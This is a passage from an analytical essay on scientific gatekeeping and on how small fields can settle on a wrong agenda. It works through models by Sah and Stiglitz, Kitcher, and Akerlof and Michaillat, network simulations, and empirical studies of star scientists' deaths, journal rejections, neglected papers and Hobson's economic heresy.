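Sah and Stiglitz explain this with two judges. A second opinion changes the outcome only when the judges disagree, so the question is whether a proposal that splits them is worth pursuing. About one split proposal in eight is good when 5 in 100 of all proposals are good, but the share falls to about one in forty when only 1 in 100 is.

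This makes Polanyi's argument strongest for unsolicited manuscripts, which he seems to have had in mind and where good ideas are very rare. It is much weaker for a considered proposal from a trained colleague. Polanyi's own theory fell somewhere between the two. He had little formal schooling in chemistry, and his son John, also a chemist, attributed the theory's long rejection to his father's amateurism.

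The calculation so far has left out the time spent reading proposals. If each proposal goes from judge to judge until one accepts it, the open field needs about 400 readings and the strict field needs 100. If each reading takes a twentieth as much time as pursuing a proposal, the break-even value in the original example rises from about 12 to 18.

### Delay, other routes and people who leave

The calculation assumes that a rejected idea is gone for good, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Electron spin was proposed again within the year. Polanyi's theory survived among specialists and in textbooks, and a later and very successful equation by Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller also includes multiple layers.

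If every rejected good idea comes back later with nine tenths of its value, the strict field loses only the remaining tenth. The break-even value then rises from about 12 to about 113 times the cost of a proposal, and gatekeeping seems to save more than it loses for all but the most important ideas. But survivorship bias makes it hard to tell how often ideas come back like this.

A rejected idea is more likely to return when people can reach it by another route. Researchers in a neighbouring subject can rediscover a mathematical result, or an instrument can produce data that raise the question again. A small field with its own vocabulary and few neighbours has fewer of these routes, so it probably loses more than a better-connected field that wrongly rejects ideas at the same rate.

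Discouraged researchers weaken the case for ruling topics out, because when someone leaves after a dismissal, the field also loses their later ideas. If that lost work increases the loss from each false rejection by half, the break-even value falls from about 12 to 8. This still leaves out people whose first proposal was bad but whose third would have been good. The strict field turns away about 88 of every 100 proposals and the open one about 56. Most of the people turned away had a bad idea, which is normal for researchers.

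Strictness also affects which proposals people bring. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), the working paper that preceded the 1985 article, notes that how an organisation makes decisions changes which projects are available to it. People may stop bringing weak ideas to a strict judge, which saves everyone time, or they may stop bringing strange ones. Which of these happens matters a great deal, and the toy calculation can't settle it.

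### How many people should work on the long shot?

So far, this section has treated each proposal as either pursued or dropped. Researchers in a field also have to decide how many people should work on each approach, and even a correct judgment that one approach is worse can lead them to divide people badly between approaches.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everybody agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so all of them, being rational, use X-rays. They have not found the structure, because only model-building could have solved the problem.

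Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks that du Toit's choice may have been irrational but that the field was better off for it.

To see how many such people a field needs, suppose that *n* researchers using method *i* succeed with probability

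$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where *pᵢ* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort and *k* measures how much each extra person helps. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With *N* people in the field, the best number to put on the more promising method is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

If the formula gives *N* or more, everyone should use the first method.

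As an invented example, let *k* be 0.2, so that each extra person closes about 18% of the gap between a method's current chance of working and its maximum. The maximum is 0.5 for the favourite and 0.1 for the long shot. A field of 5 should put everyone on the favourite. A field of 20 should put 14 people on it and 6 on the long shot, because a fifteenth person would add very little to the favourite. This is the best argument for concentration in a very small community. A leader who tells a tiny field to forget about the long shot can be right, but the same advice can become wrong as the field grows.

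Kitcher suggests that vanity may lead some researchers to volunteer for the long shot. If researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of it, an ambitious person may do better by avoiding the crowded favourite. If the long shot in the field of 20 would work with probability 0.3, prize-seekers settle with 14 on the favourite and 6 on the long shot. The field then succeeds 68% of the time, which is close to the 69.5% achieved by the best possible split and well above the 49% achieved if everyone uses the favourite.

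With the 0.1 long shot, the first person to switch would have a 1.8% chance of the prize, compared with 2.5% for staying put. So nobody switches, even though the field as a whole would be better off if six people did.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, developed this line of argument to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever is first. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so a rule that gives it little credit steers people efficiently among research programmes. Romero (2017) objects that the argument assumes findings are reliable, while the same rule discourages people from repeating experiments to check. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions also affect the division of labour, so an invisible hand isn't solely responsible for its successes or failures. Gatekeeping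 can also remove the incentive to try approaches that are unlikely to work, because someone who expects a field's leaders to ignore a success has no selfish reason to pursue it.

Some approaches also produce little until several people work on them. Kitcher models their chance of success with a curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as more people join. Suppose again that 20 people can choose between a favourite method that works with probability 0.5 and a rival that works with probability 0.3, and that each method needs 6 people to reach its full chance. Someone who switches to the rival alone has a 2.2% chance of the prize, compared with 2.5% for staying, so no one has reason to switch alone. If two people switch together, each has a 3.9% chance. Others then have reason to follow, until 13 people work on one method and 7 on the other, and the field has an 80%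 chance of success instead of 50%.

Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads could get the first few researchers to move to a new topic, if they have enough control over their students to take them along. The same kind of authority that keeps people off a topic can also get one started, provided that more than one person has that authority and they don't all want the same thing.

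## Can a small field settle on the wrong agenda and stay there?

The calculations in the last section treated the judges as fixed. In a real field, people who satisfy today's judges become judges themselves, so one generation's mistakes affect who decides in the next. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, the economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) worked out when such a field corrects itself and when it gets stuck.

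One account of how a field gets stuck compares scientists to flour beetles. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour and expected the fitter species to win. One species always died out, but sometimes the fitter one did. Flour beetles eat eggs and prefer those of other species to their own, so a species that became common could wipe out the other by eating its eggs.

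### A field that chooses its own judges

Suppose every researcher follows one of two approaches. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Established scientists train students, who adopt their adviser's approach and keep it for life. When a student comes up for a permanent post, a randomly chosen established scientist decides whether they get it. Students who fail leave the field.

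If the judges have no favourites, they reject a follower of the better approach with probability α and promote a follower of the worse approach with probability β. The power of the field is 1 − β, the probability that unbiased judges reject a follower of the worse approach. Power is higher than α because the better approach tends to lead to better work.

Now add homophily, which means favouring people who share one's own approach. Its strength is ε. As an example, let α be 0.3, power 0.4 (so β is 0.6) and ε 0.2. The chances of promotion are then:

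| Candidate | Judge follows the better approach | Judge follows the worse approach |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the better approach | 1 − (1 − ε)α = 76% | 1 − (1 + ε)α = 64% |
| Follows the worse approach | (1 − ε)β = 48% | (1 + ε)β = 72% |

Let σ be the share of established scientists who follow the better approach. A candidate faces a judge from the first column with probability σ and one from the second with probability 1 − σ. Averaging over the judges gives the lead in promotion rates that followers of the better approach have over their rivals:

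$$J(\sigma) = 1-(1+\varepsilon)(\alpha+\beta)+2\varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)\,\sigma.$$

If each established scientist trains λ students a year, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\lambda\,\sigma(1-\sigma)\,J(\sigma).$$

Everything depends on the sign of *J*, because the other factors are positive whenever both approaches have followers. If *J* is negative when σ is near zero, there is a threshold at which it changes sign:

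$$\sigma^*=\frac12\left[1-\frac{1-(\alpha+\beta)}{\alpha+\beta}\cdot\frac1\varepsilon\right].$$

In the example, the threshold σ* is about 22%. If 40% of established scientists follow the better approach, its students succeed 68.8% of the time and their rivals 62.4%, so its share grows. If only 10% follow it, its students succeed 65.2% of the time and their rivals 69.6%. Its share then shrinks, the next students face even more hostile judges, and the better approach dies out. In a field with 30 established scientists, the threshold lies between six and seven people, so one appointment or retirement could determine whether the better approach grows or dies out.

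The threshold disappears if power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.467 here. If power is 0.5, students of the better approach succeed 64% of the time even when almost every judge is against them, compared with 60% for their rivals. The better approach then wins from any starting share above zero.

Without bias, *J* is power minus α. It is positive whatever the share, so the better approach always gains and low power only slows it down. If each established scientist trains one candidate every two years, the share rises from 10% to 90% in about 44 years with power 0.5 and about 88 years with power 0.4. This fits the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a shortage of experiments delays the weeding out of bad theories but doesn't prevent it. But the delay can be so long that the difference hardly matters in practice. With power 0.31, the same rise would take almost 900 years.

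In a summary for general readers in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Michaillat warns that even the slightest bias may stop progress. That is true only if power is barely above α. In the example, the field can get stuck only if ε is more than about 0.11. An ε of 0.2 isn't slight either, since it gives a follower of the worse approach a 72% chance with a friendly judge and a 48% chance with a hostile one. Akerlof and Michaillat cite several studies in which academics favoured their own school of thought, but whether a field gets stuck depends on how large that bias is compared with the field's ability to recognise good work.

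A field that is losing the better approach can still recover if new evidence raises that approach's power, but the longer the delay, the larger the increase required. Power has to rise from 0.4 to about 0.44 when 10% of established scientists still hold the better approach, and to 0.467 when almost none do.

### What if people change sides?

The model assumes that neither students nor established scientists ever change their minds. In this it follows the historian Thomas Kuhn, who quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Beetles*, an earlier working paper (Akerlof and Michaillat 2017), lets some students defect to the other approach. If promotion doesn't distinguish the better approach from the worse at all, a few defectors preserve a small minority for whichever approach is losing, and many defectors bring the field to an even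 split. If promotion slightly favours the better approach, many defectors give it a majority from any starting point.

In the example above, the trap disappears once about one student in 100 defects to the other approach, assuming students of both approaches are equally likely to do so. At that rate, however, the escape is very slow. With one candidate per established scientist every two years, the better approach needs about 200 years to grow from 5% of the field to 20%. If about one student in 20 defects, it grows from 5% to half in a little over 40 years.

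Established scientists change their minds too, as Pauli did about electron spin. Conversions like his help the better approach, much as an increase in power does. But people who convert out of deference tend to join the larger side, which makes a wrong majority harder to overturn.

Who judges the candidates matters as much. Akerlof and Michaillat found that a field can still get stuck if a committee decides each case. In a small field, one leader may in effect judge everybody. If that leader follows the worse approach, the second column of the table applies to every candidate, and the better approach loses ground even if most established scientists hold it. But if candidates can always find a judge from their own side, followers of the better approach succeed 76% of the time and their rivals 72%. The better approach then gains ground whatever its starting share, despite the bias. Separate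 departments or funders could have this effect, as long as a post in one counts as a post in the field.

An approach can also win by producing more students. *Beetles* includes a version in which advisers on the two sides train students at different rates. With α = 0.3 and power 0.4, the worse approach wins even without bias if its advisers train over 17% more students, because 0.7/0.6 is about 1.17. An approach that is easy to teach, or that prepares students for well-paid jobs, could easily have that large an advantage.

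A young field with little evidence has low power, as in the original model, but is otherwise mostly different. Many of its members trained in other subjects or taught themselves, so few inherited an approach from an adviser. The field is unlikely to get permanently stuck as long as newcomers keep arriving with their own ideas and can find work. The more realistic dangers are a single funder or leader who judges nearly everyone, and an approach that spreads because it is easier to teach.

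### Do the historical cases fit?

Akerlof and Michaillat apply the model to the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, to an early theory that slumps come from too little spending, and to two medical treatments. In the medical cases, the profession made little use of the available evidence. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a drastic operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than milder surgery. In 1968 radical mastectomy still made up 86% of surgical treatments for the disease. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981. Young surgeons had to show that they could perform the operation but not that it worked, so the evidence hardly affected who joined the senior ranks.

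Bloodletting, by contrast, counts against the 2018 paper's claim that once a worse approach is entrenched, only an increase in power can dislodge it. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of the illness had a 76% higher death rate than those bled later. Doctors mostly ignored this finding, and a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1942. But the practice had declined greatly during the nineteenth century, according to *Beetles* because doctors had adopted new theories of disease, not because they had accepted statistical tests.

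All four are also cases in which a worse approach lasted a long time, so they show that this can happen but don't help much in estimating how often it does.

### Can researchers share too much?

A field can also get stuck when its members have no bias and tell each other everything. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers. They understand the current treatment well and put the probability that a new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they prefer, so only the last two test the new one.

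The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. A test of a better treatment has a 0.4 probability of coming out this way, so the chance of two such results is 16%. For a worse treatment the probability is 0.6, so each result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two thirds. After the researchers share their results, even the most optimistic of them gives it only a 46% chance of being better. All four go back to the current treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have put the chance at 56% and run another test.

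Unlike in an information cascade, everyone here sees all the evidence and interprets it correctly. The problem arises because they all give up at the same time.

Zollman simulated groups of researchers who had to choose between a familiar option and a new one that was slightly better. In some groups everyone saw everyone's results, and in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The rings settled on the better option more often but took longer. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable but slower. Unlucky results in one part of a sparse network didn't reach the other parts immediately, so somebody usually kept testing the new option.

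Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions. In Zollman's version, the familiar option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher made 1,000 attempts per round, but the random error in the resulting success rate was typically about 16 times as large as that difference. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new option's success rate to 51%, the ring's advantage over fully connected groups fell to less than two percentage points in groups of ten. At 52.5% it disappeared. Larger groups also benefited less from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, fully connected groups found the better option 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while rings always found it but took 1,977.

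So sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, little data and little difference between the options. Those conditions are rare among the ones Rosenstock and colleagues tried, but a small field with scarce evidence could well meet them. Choosing the worse of two approaches does little harm, however, if they differ by only one success in a thousand. The more serious case is a valuable new approach that has had only a handful of trials. The simulations give some reason for concern there, because the ring's advantage grew when researchers made fewer attempts per round.

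Even then, hiding results is a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it reduces the flow of data when data are scarce. They would rather some stubborn or curious people kept working on an approach that looks unpromising, or that the field required more evidence before giving one up. Zollman found in 2010 that simulated groups did better when their members began with beliefs that were harder to shift.

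Some evidence from real people suggests that isolation keeps ideas varied. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a contest in which 733 programmers worked on the same problem. Those who couldn't communicate with each other tried a much wider range of approaches than those who could. As well as variety, Zollman's argument requires the group to recognise the best approach in the end.

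### What should people tell each other?

More recent simulations suggest that what researchers share matters at least as much as how many people they share it with. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, compared three kinds of communication in groups of ten trying to find out whether a hypothesis was true. In some groups, members shared their raw evidence. In others, they averaged their beliefs with their neighbours', and in others they only announced whether they believed the hypothesis. When everybody interpreted evidence correctly, sharing the evidence worked best and averaging came second. Only announcing beliefs generally left groups less accurate than not communicating.

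This probably happened because listeners treated every announcement as new evidence. Each neighbour made one announcement per round for 100 rounds, so someone who held the same opinion throughout counted as 100 pieces of evidence. A leader who keeps repeating a dismissal could have a similar effect on a field.

Assaad's results don't refute Zollman's, though, because Assaad's simulated researchers kept collecting evidence about the hypothesis whatever they believed, while Zollman's stopped testing an option once they thought it was worse. Zollman's assumption is the more realistic one for choosing a research agenda.

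Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, found that researchers sometimes need to say which theory they favour. They simulated a simplified version of the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston or takes up oxygen. In a group of 16 simulated researchers, half observed how much gas was absorbed and half observed changes in the solid's weight, which was the evidence that distinguished the theories. When members shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the weight observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves came to favour oxygen.

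The messages differed from those in Assaad's study, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Assaad's researchers could only answer yes or no, so a weak hunch sounded the same as a firm conclusion. In Hallgren and colleagues' simulation, the strength of a preference reflected how well a theory had predicted past observations. A researcher who says "I'd drop this" tells colleagues much less than one who also says how much evidence supports that opinion.

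Copying whatever appears to work best can also keep a group from finding something better. *Better than Best* describes simulated groups whose members either always copied the best solution available to them or picked at random from those better than their own. The second kind of group could do better because its members kept several solutions in use for longer. In the 2,301 simulations in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026), researchers built theories from their own experiments and borrowed parts of theories that seemed successful. The stronger the preference for apparent success, the fewer possibilities the group explored. The group discarded poor theories efficiently but failed to find better ones.

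These researchers also overestimated their theories, especially when the problem was complex. They could test a theory only against data they had already collected, and they tended to run new experiments in areas where their theory already did well. When Louis and Dubova adjusted the researchers' copying habits to make the theories look as successful as possible, the theories became worse at describing the simulated world.

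## What does measurement show about leading scientists and newcomers?

A leading scientist's effect on who enters a field is hard to measure, because leaders choose their topics for reasons that also attract or deter other people. Studying what happens after leaders die helps with this problem. The timing of an active scientist's death usually has little to do with how the research was going, so if different people start publishing in the field afterwards, the death is a likely cause.

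*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The title refers to Planck's remark about opponents who eventually die. The 452 scientists came from a list of 12,935 with large grants, many citations or major honours, about 5% of the profession. Their median age at death was 61, and 185 of them died suddenly.

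The study had to define each star's field without relying on who cited or worked with whom. It started with papers from the star's last five years on which the star was last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each one, a program from the US National Library of Medicine found the papers with the most similar keywords, titles and abstracts. These clusters, which the study calls subfields, contained about 76 papers on average by the year of the star's death. One was built from a 1998 paper on spore formation in yeast by the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003.

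The researchers matched each paper with others from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations, and whose last author was a living star of about the same age. One match for the yeast paper was about the hepatitis C virus. In all, they compared 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 matched subfields that did not.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed. Suppose outsiders' papers fall from 10 a year to 8 in a subfield whose star died, and from 10 to 7 in its matches. Without the death, output would presumably have fallen to 7, so the estimated effect of the death is a rise of about 14%. In the real data, too, activity was declining in both groups by the time of the death, and outsiders' output declined less steeply where the star had died. An "increase" in this study therefore means an increase relative to the matched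 subfields.

### Who publishes after a star dies?

After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Papers by outsiders, people who had never written with the star, rose by 8.6% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 15%). Total output, excluding the star's own papers, rose by 5.2%, which could be chance. The collaborators' decline and the outsiders' increase both grew over time, and after five years the increase offset the decline.

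In absolute terms the rise is small. Outsiders published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so 8.6% amounts to one extra paper every three or four years. But the extra papers were much more likely than usual to become highly cited:

| Long-run citations, relative to other papers of the same year | Change in outsiders' papers after a star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
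| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are small enough to be chance. The last three are not.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Few were the star's direct rivals, and they weren't necessarily young. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent work and on ideas from outside it, and they were less likely to cite the star. Their papers mostly didn't overturn the subfield's accepted views. In the homophily model, students inherit an approach from their advisers, but here scientists who had been working on something else brought the new ideas.

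### Why had the outsiders stayed away?

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking outsiders' grants and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only 3 of the 452 stars sat on panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, and another 3 edited journals. Six people are too few to account for an effect across thousands of subfields.

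The study concludes that the prospect of challenging a star was enough to keep outsiders away. Outsiders' output rose by about 18% after the death of a star in the better-funded half of the group and by about 1% after the death of one in the other half. When the stars were divided by citations instead, the increases were 13% for the more-cited half and 4% for the less-cited half, a difference that could be due to chance.

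This evidence is indirect, because publication records don't include people's reasons. A star can also discourage people by refereeing their papers or writing their references, but the data don't cover either. And an outsider may stay away because they expect a famous laboratory to solve the problem first, which is ordinary competition and doesn't depend on the star's opinion of the topic.

The star's circle may keep deterring outsiders after the star dies. Among the more highly cited stars, outsiders' output rose by about 7% in subfields where the scientists formed a tight-knit group of co-authors, and by about 14% in looser ones. This difference isn't statistically significant either. Outsiders' output rose by 14% where fewer of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, but showed no detectable rise where more had. So control of money may matter after all, through the star's surviving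 collaborators.

These results don't establish that the stars had been holding science back. The outsiders' total output didn't rise, so their new papers replaced papers they would have written elsewhere, and nobody knows how good those would have been. In the 2015 working paper of the same title, which gave the same 8.6% figure, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin wrote that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long", but they drew no policy conclusions in the published article. They add that gatekeeping might help a very young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods to build on.

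They also warn against applying their findings to other fields. Most life scientists work in small, nearly independent subfields. Where research depends on expensive equipment, insiders are more likely to take over after a leader dies. Where people work alone or in very small groups, newcomers may meet less resistance to begin with. Isolation probably matters too, because a small field with few neighbours has fewer outsiders who could move in. Even a life-science subfield of only 76 papers had plenty of trained people working nearby, since US medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015.

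Openings can also appear while the old leaders are still at work. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before 2013, when methods based on large neural networks began to take over. For each year, they scored how closely a person's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After the change, an extra 10 points of similarity was associated with slightly more papers but a citation rank about two percentile points lower. Successful researchers and those in established teams changed direction more slowly. Bao and colleagues suggest that this left room for people of lower status, because the leaders' expertise had lost value. The difference in citation rank is small, though, and citations in a fast-moving field partly reflect fashion.

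### What do journals turn away?

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62 of them. Another 757 were published elsewhere, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition. Papers that reviewers rated higher generally received more citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to a reviewer.

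If the journals had chosen 62 of the 819 published papers by lottery, they would have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time. Rejection without review was also normal, since 77% of the manuscripts had been rejected this way by at least one of the journals. These rejections are therefore weak evidence that editors are hostile to exceptional work. They are better evidence that editors can't recognise it, because if editors had been three times as likely to accept a top paper as an average one, they would have missed all 14 only about 3% of the time.

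Some of these rejections may not have been mistakes. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) replied as executive editor of *The BMJ*, one of the three journals. She said the journal chooses papers for things like their likely effect on clinical practice and doesn't aim for citations. She added that editors mostly choose what will interest their readers, which is a different job from checking whether a study is sound.

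Other studies suggest that journals usually reject the less influential papers. *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* found that 13 of 485 articles rejected by the journal and published elsewhere received more than five citations over about a year, compared with 80 of 110 articles that the journal published. The journal's own visibility probably explains some of this gap. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* largely avoids this problem by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. For 93% of journals, the rejected papers did worse than the median paper there.

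Journal decisions are only a proxy for informal gatekeeping, which usually happens before anyone has written a manuscript. Informal judges may do worse than editors because they often react to a half-formed idea, but they may also do better because they can ask questions.

The hurdle for newcomers may be finding somebody to vouch for them. Until recently, most first-time authors needed only a university email address to post a paper on arXiv, a large public server for research papers. arXiv tightened the rule for mathematics in December 2025 and for all other subjects in January 2026. A newcomer without an earlier paper in the subject now needs a personal endorsement from an established author. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, estimates that the change reduced the rate of first-time submitters by about 13% overall, by 21% in computer science, and by nearly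 half in economics and quantitative biology.

Wang argues that the rule hurts most in fields where researchers have few co-authors, because newcomers there know few possible endorsers. The differences between fields don't fit this explanation very well. Mathematicians have the fewest co-authors, yet the number of newcomers in mathematics fell by only about 6%. Quantitative biology lost far more newcomers than computer science, although researchers in the two fields have about the same number of co-authors.

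It is also unclear where the missing biologists went. Wang thinks many moved to bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, where submissions rose by about 24 a day. But arXiv's quantitative biology section lost fewer than two newcomers a day, so most of that rise must have another cause. The study also measures the number of people, not the quality of their papers, and arXiv introduced the rule because it was receiving many poor papers. Still, the study is decent evidence that having to find a sponsor keeps some people out.

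### Papers that wait decades for readers

Some published papers attract almost no attention for years and then suddenly become popular. Eugene Garfield, who created the first large citation index for science, was writing about such papers by 1970. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), a history of the idea, interest revived in 2004 when Anthony van Raan renamed them Sleeping Beauties.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for them among 22 million papers. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real record fell below the line. If *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓₜ* is the height of the line and *tₘ* is the best year, the score is

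$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}.$$

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0, while one that gets no citations for ten years and then 10 in a single year scores 45. The highest score was 11,600, and the scores were continuous, with no gap between papers recognized late and ordinary ones. Delayed recognition is therefore a matter of degree, and Ke and colleagues argue that it is less exceptional than earlier studies suggested.

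The highest-scoring paper is a 1906 study of adsorption by Herbert Freundlich, which began to attract many citations in 2002. A 1916 paper by Irving Langmuir ranks eleventh, and its citations rose in 2003. Freundlich was an established specialist and Langmuir a Nobel laureate, so neither was an outcast whom the field had silenced. In most of the extreme cases, researchers in a different discipline seem to have found a use for the paper. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own subject. Citation counts can show that a paper was neglected, but not whether anybody discouraged the work.

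Ke and colleagues also left out nearly 13 million papers that had never been cited. Measuring how often ignored papers recover requires counting the ones that don't. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, did this for about 4.3 million medical papers that averaged no more than one citation a year in their first five years. Only 5,247 of them, about one in 800, averaged at least five a year over the next five. The chance of recovery falls quickly with time. Among the most recent papers they could compare, about an eighth as many recovered after going twice as long with so few citations.

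This is a real base rate, but it measures how much attention papers receive. A paper with three citations can still be correct and useful, and most of the 4.3 million papers were probably never controversial enough for anyone to dismiss them.

### The missing base rate

Survivorship bias makes electron spin and other famous vindications a poor guide to how often dismissed ideas are right. It can make the rate look too high or too low, because historians seldom write about dismissed ideas that failed and can't write about good ones that everybody forgot.

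Suppose a field dismisses *N* ideas, a share *g* of them are good, and somebody later proves the worth of a share *r* of the good ones. The number of vindications is then

$$V=N\times g\times r.$$

Here are three invented fields with the same number of vindications:

| | Field A | Field B | Field C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas dismissed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that were good | 0.5% | 10% | 25% |
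| Share of the good ones later vindicated | 100% | 5% | 20% |
| Vindications | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Good ideas still lost | 0 | 95 | 20 |

A historian who knew only the five success stories couldn't tell these fields apart, even though leaders in field A are almost always right to dismiss an idea and leaders in field C are wrong a quarter of the time. Field A also eventually recovers from every mistake.

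Judging the gatekeepers requires comparing the share of dismissed ideas that were good with the share of pursued ideas that were good. If both shares are 10% in field B, the leaders' opinions don't help separate good ideas from bad ones. If 10% of the dismissed ideas are good but 60% of the pursued ones are, the leaders are sorting ideas well, although they have still dismissed 100 good ones.

To measure directly what share of dismissed ideas are good, somebody would have to list ideas as the field dismissed them, pick some at random and pay people to pursue them. Testing 200 ideas for six months each would take 100 years of one person's work, and dismissing ideas is meant to save that kind of effort. If 2 of the 200 were good, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Six months may also be too short. Polanyi's theory of adsorption would have failed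 such a test in 1921 because nobody could yet calculate the force it relied on.

None of these studies counts informal dismissals in this way, and even listing them would be difficult. Journals keep a file on every manuscript, but a discouraging remark over lunch usually leaves no record, and neither does an idea that nobody dared to mention. Historians know about Kronig's evening in Tübingen largely because electron spin became famous within a year or so and physicists wrote letters about who had thought of it first.

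People can also disagree about whether an idea has been vindicated. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment near room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists came to regard the subject as disreputable. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of cold fusion, argues that the critics were reckless and very probably dismissed some interesting new science. It acknowledges that it was not written by detached observers. On its view cold fusion was a false rejection, while most physicists would call it a correct dismissal. People still argue about cold fusion because it is notorious, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens to ideas that a field quietly drops.

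## What did early schools of economics keep off the agenda?

In 1889 the English lecturer J. A. Hobson and the businessman A. F. Mummery published *The Physiology of Industry*, which argued that a country can save too much and that this causes slumps. Most economists of the time thought the idea absurd, and Hobson later said that he lost work because of the book. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes, the best-known economist of his day, praised it as the start of an epoch. His praise made the case famous, but the record is more mixed than this summary suggests.

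### Say's law

Hobson and Mummery were attacking Say's law, which is named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say and usually shortened to "supply creates its own demand." The law holds that anyone who sells goods receives an income of the same value and uses it to buy other goods. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the early nineteenth century, wrote that people always buy products with other products or with services, and that money is only the medium of exchange. On this view, producers can make too many hats and too few shoes, but they can't make too much of everything.

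Saving seems to be an exception, since saved money isn't spent. The standard reply was that savers lend their money to businesses, which spend it on machines and wages. If people want to save more than businesses want to borrow, interest rates fall until the two amounts match. Extra saving then only moves spending from bread to machines, which makes the country richer later. Many economists also believed that thrift created jobs, because employers paid wages out of a fund of past savings.

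By 1889 economists had largely abandoned the wages-fund theory but praised thrift as before. Hobson and Mummery could explain this only by the "commanding authority of the great men who asserted it". Thomas Malthus had raised a similar objection to saving in letters to Ricardo in 1821 and 1822, without success. In chapter 23 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes wrote that later economists got rid of the problem "not by solving it but by not mentioning it". Keynes was attacking the same orthodoxy and looking for predecessors, so he wasn't a neutral historian.

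### What did the book cost Hobson?

Hobson was a schoolteacher in Exeter when he met Mummery, a famous mountaineer. He defended the orthodox view against Mummery's arguments for a long time before giving in. According to the University of Exeter's short biography, *HOBSON, John Atkinson*, Mummery was the lead writer of their book.

Hobson described what happened next in a 1935 address called "Confessions of an Economic Heretic", which Keynes quotes at length. He had just left schoolteaching to give public courses known as university extension lectures. The London board refused to let him teach political economy. He learned that an economics professor had read the book and thought it about as rational as an attempt to prove the earth is flat. Then the Charity Organisation Society, which had invited him to prepare lectures on economics, withdrew the invitation without explanation. Oxford's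 extension movement did let him lecture in the provinces, where he kept to practical questions about working-class life.

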